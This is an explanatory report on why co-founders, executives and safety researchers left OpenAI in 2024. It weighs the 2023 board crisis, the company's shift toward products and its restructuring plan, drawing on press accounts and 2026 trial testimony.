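# How observers linked OpenAI's 2024 departures to the 2023 board crisis and the company's restructuring

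## Who left OpenAI in 2024, and how many co-founders remained?

Between February and December 2024, OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, lost three of its co-founders, its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and many of its safety researchers. The press often called these exits an exodus. Many observers traced them to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Others pointed to a turn from research to products, or to a plan to convert OpenAI's commercial arm into a different kind of company. OpenAI said the departures were personal decisions unrelated to that plan.

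Judging between these readings requires knowing who left and when, but press accounts from 2024 are inconsistent. In a single week that August, some outlets reported that three of OpenAI's eleven co-founders remained, while others reported that only two did.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said that donors, including Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

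That expectation did not last. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they thought a charity could raise. They set up a commercial subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

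The nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the subsidiary's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. The charter's aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit everyone. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

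Under this arrangement, an investor could put billions of dollars into OpenAI without gaining a vote on who ran it. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. At OpenAI, control started with the nonprofit, which wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

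In September 2024, reporters learned that OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's 2019 agreements had instead put its charter first. A PBC also needs no cap on profits. OpenAI completed a changed version of the restructuring in October 2025. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has become OpenAI Group PBC.

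### The board crisis

In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. They said in a statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit within hours. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman their own new research unit. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed an open letter against the board, according to The Irish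 Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*) and threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. Sutskever signed it too. Under a deal reached by 22 November, Altman returned as chief executive, Brockman as president and Murati as chief technology officer. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

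The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but almost all of the staff said they would leave if he did not return. Altman emphasized their loyalty in a message to the company that he and Taylor published at the end of November, writing, "We didn't lose a single employee." He also listed seventeen members of the leadership team by first name and said they were ready to run OpenAI without him. At least six of them left within a year: Mira Murati, Bob McGrew, Lilian Weng, Miles Brundage, Jan Leike and John Schulman.

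### The departures, month by month

The table below covers the thirteen exits of 2024 that matter most to the later debate. It lists only prominent people, so it can't be used to estimate OpenAI's turnover rate. By mid-May, Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI resignations are reaching an alarming level* had named eleven key people who had left, at least seven of whom are not in the table.

| Left (2024) | Who | Role at OpenAI | What came next |
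|---|---|---|---|
| February | Andrej Karpathy | Research scientist, co-founder | Founded Eureka Labs, an education start-up |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
| May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-founder | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May | Jan Leike | Co-head of the Superalignment team | Anthropic |
| By August | Peter Deng | Vice-president of consumer product | Felicis, a venture capital firm |
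| August | John Schulman | Research scientist, co-founder | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| 25 September | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| 25 September | Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | Announced a break |
| 25 September | Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research | Thinking Machines Lab, then OpenAI again |
| October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Independent policy research |
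| November | Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research and safety | Thinking Machines Lab |
| November | Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, AGI Readiness team | Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare |
| December | Alec Radford | Researcher, lead author of the first GPT paper | Independent research |

Deng may have left before August 2024, although accounts usually list him among that month's departures. The news of his exit broke together with Schulman's, but a spokesperson said at the time that he had left "in recent months", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic*. Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022, told Fortune (2024) in an interview that August that he had quit in April.

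Sutskever and Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024) noted that the company had pledged a fifth of its existing computing resources to that goal.

Murati announced her departure on 25 September, and McGrew and Zoph followed within hours. Maginative (2024) reported that Mark Chen became senior vice-president of research and would run the research organisation with Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Pachocki had resigned in protest on the day the board fired Altman, and returned with him.

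The late-autumn departures drew less coverage than September's, though two came from the same small team. Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. When he announced his departure in October, OpenAI was dissolving the AGI Readiness team and moving its members elsewhere. Campbell, who had worked on that team, announced at the end of November that she was leaving too. Weng, who had led the work on safety systems for models already in use, also left. Radford, whose research had started the GPT series of language models, was the last to leave that year.

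Few of the thirteen left the field, and several ended up working together again. Schulman stayed for only about half a year at Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. In a statement included in the forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he confirmed that he had left Anthropic for an opportunity he found "extremely compelling", which turned out to be Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. Zoph and Weng went there too. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Murati had lost Zoph and several colleagues, and Zoph went back to OpenAI.

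### Counting the co-founders

The most widely repeated figure in 2024 was the number of co-founders still at OpenAI. It is based on the December 2015 announcement, in which OpenAI named eleven people. Sutskever was research director and Brockman chief technology officer. OpenAI listed seven others as founding members: Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung, Trevor Blackwell and Pamela Vagata. Altman and Musk were co-chairs.

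In July 2024, *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) correctly counted four remaining co-founders: Altman, Brockman, Schulman and Zaremba. On 5 August, Schulman announced his move to Anthropic, and that evening Brockman announced a leave of absence until the end of the year. After that, the count depended on whether writers included Brockman. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, followed the news site TechCrunch in including him and counted three. The South China Morning Post left him out and wrote that only Altman and Zaremba remained. That autumn, Sherwood News also counted three, including "technically Brockman".

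M.G. Siegler, a technology investor and commentator, also counted two remaining co-founders, excluding Brockman. In *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil* he acknowledged that Brockman planned to come back, but recalled that people had kept saying the same of Sutskever after the board crisis. His doubt was reasonable, since Altman had written in November 2023 that he and Sutskever were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI, and Sutskever left six months later. But Brockman's post suggested that he would return. He called the leave his first chance to relax in nine years and added that "we still have a safe AGI to build".

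Brockman returned in November 2024, some weeks before his leave was due to end, so three was the right count both in August and at the end of the year. The departure dates, most of which Siegler compiled, show that the other eight co-founders did not all leave after the board crisis. But a reader who sees "three of eleven" in an article about the crisis's aftermath will easily assume that they did, or even that they left because of it.

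| Co-founder | Left OpenAI | In post in early November 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Pamela Vagata | About 2016 | No |
| Trevor Blackwell | 2017 | No |
| Vicki Cheung | 2017 | No |
| Durk Kingma | 2018 | No |
| Elon Musk | February 2018 (board seat) | No |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2017; returned 2023; left again February 2024 | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Yes |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | On leave August to November 2024 | Yes |
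| Wojciech Zaremba | Moved to the OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Still chief executive | Yes |

Vagata's departure date is the least certain. Siegler found no mention of OpenAI on her LinkedIn profile and guessed that she stayed less than a year. A somewhat later date would not change the count, since she was not among the six co-founders at the company in 2023.

Five of the eight departed co-founders had therefore left by the end of 2018, before OpenAI had a commercial subsidiary and about five years before the board fired Altman. Neither the crisis nor the plan for a PBC can have influenced their exits. Unlike the others, Musk was a co-chair and donor who gave up a board seat, not an employee who resigned.

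The six co-founders still at OpenAI when the crisis began are a better baseline for judging its effect. Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman left between February and August 2024, so OpenAI lost half of that group in less than nine months. Siegler counted Brockman as gone and put the loss at four out of six. Because the group is so small, counting one man's sabbatical as a departure raises the proportion from a half to two-thirds, so neither fraction deserves much weight.

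The timing of the departures is more striking than the proportion of co-founders who left. After 2018, no co-founder left OpenAI for more than five years, apart from the few days of the board crisis, and Karpathy came back. Then three left within six months. The usual count of three co-founders remaining out of eleven makes the loss after the crisis look larger than it was, because it includes those who left early. It also doesn't show how suddenly a long period of stability ended.

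The co-founder count is also a weak measure of the 2024 departures because most of the people who left that year were not co-founders. On 25 September OpenAI lost its chief research officer and its chief technology officer, Murati, who had joined in 2018, yet the number of remaining co-founders stayed at three. Other measures from the period are flawed too. In *Only one person is left from this iconic photo*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) observed that of the four people in a March 2023 photo (Altman, Brockman, Murati and Sutskever), only Altman was still actively working at OpenAI. That was accurate on the day, but it again depended on Brockman's leave.

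Two years later Brockman had more authority than before he went away. *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an article in The Verge which reported that by August 2026 he was running OpenAI's day-to-day operations while Altman remained chief executive. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* describes him telling the chief revenue officer that month that her time at the company was ending. He was still president in October, when *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported on an internal dispute.

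In March 2026 Bret Taylor, the chair of the OpenAI Foundation, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba was joining the Foundation as head of AI resilience, a programme that covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children (Taylor, 2026). Zaremba made the case for this work in June in an interview with Heath (2026), *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. So in late 2026 two of the eleven co-founders, Altman and Brockman, work at the company itself, and Zaremba works for the charity that controls it.

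## Did people leave because Altman was fired and came back?

Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman all left within nine months of the board crisis, and Murati resigned the month after Schulman. Some writers inferred from this timing that the crisis had caused the departures. Dupré (2026), in the Futurism news article *Under Threat of Perjury*, wrote that Altman's return had kicked off "a domino-like chain of other departures, Murati's included". Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*, from September 2024, drew a looser connection, reporting that Murati's exit had revived questions that had surrounded OpenAI since Altman's firing.

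Observers who blamed the crisis often did not separate three explanations, though any one of them alone could have led someone to leave. Some meant that people who had acted against Altman could not stay once he was back. Others meant that his return had weakened the board as a check on him, so staff who worried about safety stopped trusting the company. Still others meant that managers hired after the crisis had changed the company that longer-serving employees had joined.

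### What the board had against Altman

When the directors fired Altman for not being "consistently candid", they gave no examples. Former director Helen Toner said more in video testimony at Musk v. Altman, the federal jury trial in April and May 2026 over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman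 told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In earlier pre-trial testimony under oath, given in October 2025 and recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots, and he thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo. He sent them a memo as a disappearing email but did not send it to Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

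The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He agreed in the deposition that the memo was 52 pages long, while other accounts say it was about 70. The higher figure may include other material, since Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

Much of the memo came from Murati, including most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever said he "fully believed" what she told him, and he did not check her accounts with the colleagues they concerned. He said this had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". One section of the memo covered what Altman had told Murati about a lawyer's opinion on an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Dupré, Murati said in her own deposition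 that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip that board. This appears to be the same episode. She made the allegation under oath, but her testimony isn't independent support for a memo she largely supplied.

Complaints about Altman also predated the crisis. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had obtained memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei. Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader who later co-founded Anthropic, had left OpenAI years before the board fired Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

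The memos and testimony are good evidence of conflict at the top of OpenAI before November 2023, and they help explain why the directors fired Altman. Far less of the testimony deals with the separate question of why particular people resigned six or ten months later.

### Sutskever

The day after Murati resigned, Meyer and Goldman (2024) wrote in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention*, published by Fortune, that investors would probably prefer a leadership team without executives associated with "a coup against the boss", and that her exit would finally give them one. This suggested a link between disloyalty and departure, but they did not say that anyone had forced her out.

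Sutskever fits this explanation better than anyone else. He was the only OpenAI employee among the four directors who fired Altman, and he lost his board seat when Altman returned. He was barely visible after the crisis, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), and left the company six months later.

Sutskever apparently had not changed his mind about Altman when he changed sides during the crisis. He told the court that he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. In his deposition, he described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission, and he disagreed. He was also "very unhappy" about a proposal, which the directors discussed that weekend, for Anthropic to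 merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. In May 2026 he still described the conduct he had documented as "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters.

Sutskever had also misjudged the staff. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who has written a biography of Altman, reported in March 2025 that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the firing. When a lawyer later read him the passage, Sutskever said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". After the firing, almost all of them threatened to leave. He probably could not have gone on leading OpenAI's research as before.

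Sutskever himself gave a different reason when Musk's lawyer asked him in the deposition why he had left. "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," he replied, and he said it had felt more suitable for a new company. This appears to be the only sworn statement in which any of the prominent people who left in 2024 gives a reason for going. The lawyer did not ask him to elaborate and went straight on to the value of Sutskever's shares.

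The answer agrees with what Sutskever wrote when he resigned. Hetzner reported that Sutskever mentioned a personal project, praised Altman, Brockman and Murati, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He had reasons to be tactful, since he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion during the trial and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he still confirmed under oath that he had accused its chief executive of lying, so there is no strong reason to think he invented the new vision to protect his money.

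Both explanations can be true. By his own account, Sutskever wanted Altman gone for at least a year and kept working at OpenAI throughout. His situation changed in November 2023, when he tried to remove Altman and failed. After that, a new research idea would have been easier to pursue elsewhere, particularly as the dispute had already involved his own job. One of his complaints in the memo was that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

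The idea that Altman's side also targeted Sutskever's allies has much less support. OpenAI reportedly fired two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for leaking information. DailyAI's *OpenAI's superalignment meltdown* mentions speculation by unnamed insiders that the real reason was their closeness to Sutskever, but no testimony or document has supported this.

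### Murati

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Murati had played a "pivotal role" in Altman's firing. According to Axios, she called the story an attempt by the previous board to "scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims". Meyer and Goldman wrote that she also denied complaining to the board about Altman's management.

Later evidence supports much of the newspaper's account of what Murati did, but not the idea that she wanted Altman out. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", and his memo contained many of her screenshots. In recorded testimony that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said that Altman had told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", had undermined her as chief technology officer, and had set executives against one another. But according to Khaleej Times, she also said that she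 had wanted him to stay as chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing, and had feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

Murati's messages from that week clarify little. When Altman asked her during his brief removal whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Hayden Field of The Verge reviewed the exhibits and concluded in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that they mostly confuse Murati's own story.

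In the transcript of a June 2026 Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), Murati says that she gave the board feedback because it asked for it, and that she stands by what she said. This is compatible with her earlier denial only if she meant that she had not gone to the directors uninvited. She says that when they made her interim chief executive, she realised their decision could be catastrophic and acted to hold the team together. She thinks OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded otherwise. She also says that there was no transition plan, and that she regrets not having asked more about it.

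Murati had helped to build the case against Altman and then helped to bring him back. She returned as chief technology officer and kept the job for ten months, which suggests that he could tolerate at least some people who had acted against him. Their relationship may still have been damaged. Sutskever's memo, written before the firing, already alleged "subtle retaliation" against her for giving feedback. But no public evidence shows that Altman pushed her out in 2024, or that she resigned because of the old conflict.

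Murati said at the time that she was leaving "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". When Chang later asked whether she had been running towards something or away from it, Murati said towards, "once I figured out what the thing was". That qualification suggests she may not yet have had a definite plan for Thinking Machines Lab when she resigned, in which case the new company can't be the whole explanation. She then described her own strong view of how AI should be developed. Chang also asked whether people should trust Altman. Murati did not say yes or no, and talked instead about the need for checks and balances. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* describes this answer as a sidestep.

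### Brockman, Karpathy and McGrew

Opposition to Altman does not explain Brockman's leave of absence. Brockman resigned in solidarity with Altman in November 2023, and Sutskever had written critical memos about both men. Meyer and Goldman mentioned Brockman's sabbatical in the same passage as the exits of Sutskever and the safety researchers, but called him "a fierce Altman ally".

Karpathy denied that any incident had prompted his departure. He wrote in February 2024 that "nothing 'happened'" and that he was not leaving because of "any particular event, issue or drama". He called the past year at OpenAI "really great" and said he was leaving for personal projects, according to IANS's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy leaves company*. At Futurism, Al-Sibai quoted the denial but still presented his exit as the first major staff shake-up since the November "debacle", which was a statement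 about timing. People who leave a famous company have reasons to be polite, but nothing from the trial or the investigations contradicts Karpathy, and he had not been on the board that fired Altman.

In his memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew, the chief research officer who left with Murati, so he evidently thought McGrew had something to add. Sutskever did not know whether they ever spoke to him. The suggestion does not show that McGrew joined an attempt to remove Altman, and it is little evidence of why he resigned ten months later.

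### Did safety staff lose trust because the board lost?

The departures of safety researchers need a different explanation, since most of them had no part in the firing. Law professor Peter Salib (2024) offered one in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, published that May, a week after Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. He pointed out that the directors most concerned with safety had tried to remove Altman and had lost their own seats instead. Safety staff then began to leave. They believed that AI could be catastrophic and worked at the leading company in the field, with the best models to study. Salib argued that they would give that up only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to their work.

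Part of Salib's reasoning is circular as an explanation of why people left. He conceded that the crisis could at first have looked like ordinary corporate politics, and he used the later departures to argue that it had been about safety. That reading of the crisis therefore can't be separate evidence of why they left. He also didn't address a simpler possibility, that a researcher might hope to do the same work better at a rival company.

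Some of those who left spoke of lost trust. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Samuel (2024) made this the theme of *I lost trust*, a Vox article on the collapse of the Superalignment team. Vox counted at least five other safety-minded employees who had left since the board tried to fire Altman, and insiders described a loss of faith in his leadership. This is better evidence than the order of events because it includes a named person's own reason. But Kokotajlo's complaint was about OpenAI's leaders and how they would handle AGI, and he did not say in that statement that he would have stayed if the old board had survived.

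How much weaker the board became is also debatable. In a post about the New Yorker investigation, Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) describes Altman as returning within a week to "purge the board". According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that Altman's allies have filled the board and that an independent inquiry into the allegations against him produced no written report. The purge was not complete, since D'Angelo, who had probably asked for Sutskever's memo, stayed on. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of the two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, he said no. The missing report is the more serious problem, because it left employees with no full account of whether the allegations were true.

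Nearly everyone had signed the employee letter, and Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, contrasted that solidarity with the exits of September 2024. But people could support Altman's return without trusting him. Sutskever signed to save the company, and Murati wanted Altman to stay although she thought he had at times deceived her. Some employees may have reasoned the same way, then left once OpenAI was no longer in danger.

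Staff also had reasons for distrust that did not depend on the crisis. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the Superalignment team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, rather than the 20% it was promised. That shortfall could have led researchers to leave regardless of who was on the board.

### The managers who came in

In the same September 2024 article, Meyer and Goldman wrote that many members of OpenAI's leadership were now "post-coup hires with more traditional Big Tech backgrounds", and that the wider intake of staff from ordinary technology companies had changed the culture. They did not name any of these leaders. A researcher who had recently left told them that OpenAI had "regressed to the mean" and become just another flashy technology company. The researcher also worried about how well the company assessed the risks of its own systems.

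This account describes a real change, but it does not explain the departures of research leaders well. Their successors, Pachocki and Mark Chen, had both worked at OpenAI before the crisis. On the day Murati resigned, Altman also put Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had joined in 2017, in charge of a new team to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. New managers elsewhere in the company may still have made OpenAI less attractive to researchers, as the researcher who spoke to Meyer and Goldman suggested. But a fast-growing company with a very popular product would probably have hired such managers even if its board had never fired Altman.

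## Did the turn to products and the for-profit plan drive people out?

Many observers thought the growth of OpenAI's business had pushed researchers out. They usually gave two reasons together, that OpenAI had begun to put products ahead of research and safety and that it was about to free itself from the nonprofit that controlled it. A September 2024 Wall Street Journal story, summarised in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), combined them. But a researcher could object to hurried launches without having an opinion about corporate structure. Staff had worked under commercial pressure since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, whereas the plan to end nonprofit control became public only in 2024, after several of the best-known people had left.

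### Leike and Kokotajlo

Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, complained most bluntly about products, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for "quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the same thread, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for experiments. That fits The New Yorker's later report that the Superalignment team received only a small part of what OpenAI had promised it.

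Leike gave this reason publicly as he left, and there is little cause to doubt it. He objected to how OpenAI divided its attention and computing power. He can't have opposed selling AI products altogether, because he then joined Anthropic, which also sells them.

Daniel Kokotajlo had quit a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what they could publish. He had started to think about leaving before the board crisis, and the removal of the safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". In his case, at least, both the crisis and the company's changing priorities contributed to his decision to leave.

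### How many safety staff left?

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. These figures are the source of the claim that OpenAI lost nearly half its safety researchers in 2024.

The number is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. He still had friends doing this work at OpenAI, so he may have been well informed, and the company's spokesperson did not offer a different figure in reply. But his estimate covers only people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI. OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models, and some members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Articles that reported his estimate as "nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers"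 made the loss sound broader than he had claimed.

Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected they shared his fears. At least one person on Goldman's list of departed safety staff, John Schulman, gave a different reason.

Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and to return to "hands-on technical work", according to Fortune (2025). He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and said the company's leaders had been committed to it. He was in a good position to judge because, as Futurism notes, he had led alignment for products such as ChatGPT and became OpenAI's senior safety researcher after Leike left.

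Schulman may have been partly polite, since he was leaving for a rival to do more alignment research "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". But anyone who takes Leike at his word should believe Schulman too. Both could be right, because they had worked on different problems. Schulman's alignment work improved a product that OpenAI was selling, while Leike's concerned systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI's leaders could have supported Schulman's work generously and neglected Leike's.

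### Rushed launches

The Wall Street Journal extended the argument beyond safety staff, counting more than 20 researchers and executives who had left in 2024. Employees described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing to the newspaper. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) concluded that product teams seemed to be winning most internal disputes over speed and safety.

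Fortune's reporters confirmed parts of the story through their own sources. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) report in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that OpenAI scheduled the launch of GPT-4o for 13 May 2024 because Google's developer conference was the next day. Safety staff had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. They begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not move.

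The safety team had not finished its checks when GPT-4o launched, though its preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that the model might exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or behaviour. OpenAI blamed that result on a flaw in the later tests and said it had followed a "deliberate and empirical safety process".

A similar dispute preceded the release of o1, a model built for reasoning, on 12 September. A source told Kahn and colleagues that many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready, but Altman pushed ahead, largely to impress investors. Barret Zoph's team, which refines models after their main training, was still working on o1 weeks after the launch, although OpenAI normally finishes that step before release. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release and said it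 demonstrated rigorous evaluation.

The friction over GPT-4o was probably real. The sources are anonymous, but two news organisations heard similar accounts. The friction is harder to connect to particular resignations. Kokotajlo had already left when GPT-4o came out. Leike resigned the week it launched, but over a disagreement that he said was much older.

Murati and Zoph are more likely to have left because of the turn to products, since they resigned less than two weeks after OpenAI released o1. Kahn and colleagues thought the pressure had taken a toll on Murati. Her spokesperson denied that launches or management troubles had played any role and said that, after "big wins", she "felt it was the right time to step away". A spokesperson would probably say that anyway, but no one has produced a statement from Murati that contradicts it. Wojciech Zaremba wrote that he and Zoph had had "a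 fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". That sounds like a fight between researchers over resources, which can also happen in a laboratory with no products.

### Campbell and the two safety teams

Rosie Campbell explained her departure under oath on 7 May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. She said OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined, and staff often talked about AGI and safety. Over time it became "more like a product-focused organization", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

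She left after OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team. Managers offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none where she could do the work she wanted. About half the team left OpenAI rather than move, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

OpenAI dissolved its two long-term safety teams about five months apart in 2024. Bloomberg reported on 17 May that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research, and Miles Brundage announced the end of the AGI Readiness team on 23 October. Press accounts of Campbell's testimony blur these dates. The Mendocino Voice (2026) says she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams would be dissolved, and TechCrunch places the closures in the same period.

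OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after both its leaders had resigned, so the closure can't be why they left. Campbell, by contrast, resigned after her own team had closed and named the closure as a reason.

Brundage's case is less clear, because he announced his resignation and the AGI Readiness team's closure together. Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024) lists his reasons: he could have more impact outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and had done what he came to do. He warned that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, but Quartz reports that he thought the same of every other leading laboratory, which makes the warning a reason to work on policy independently and hardly a complaint about OpenAI in particular.

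Campbell conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that building AGI probably required a great deal of money and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than xAI, Musk's AI company. But she also said that computing power for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These answers are consistent if the mission is more than building AGI, and in her farewell message in November 2024 Campbell had reminded colleagues that it was not simply to "build AGI".

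That message also makes Campbell's testimony more credible, because she had given this explanation 18 months before she appeared as a witness for Musk, OpenAI's opponent. She told colleagues in 2024 that she could not see a place for her kind of work at the company, and that some of the changes of the previous year had unsettled her.

Her account gives the best evidence of how a turn to products could lead a safety researcher to leave OpenAI. The company closed the team that did her research, and the remaining jobs didn't interest her. It did not have to dismiss her or forbid the research for her to leave.

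### The plan to end nonprofit control

Rumours had circulated for a few months that Altman was considering making OpenAI a more conventional company. On 13 September, Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change* that Altman had confirmed the plan at a staff meeting. He told employees that the nonprofit would give up control, probably in 2025.

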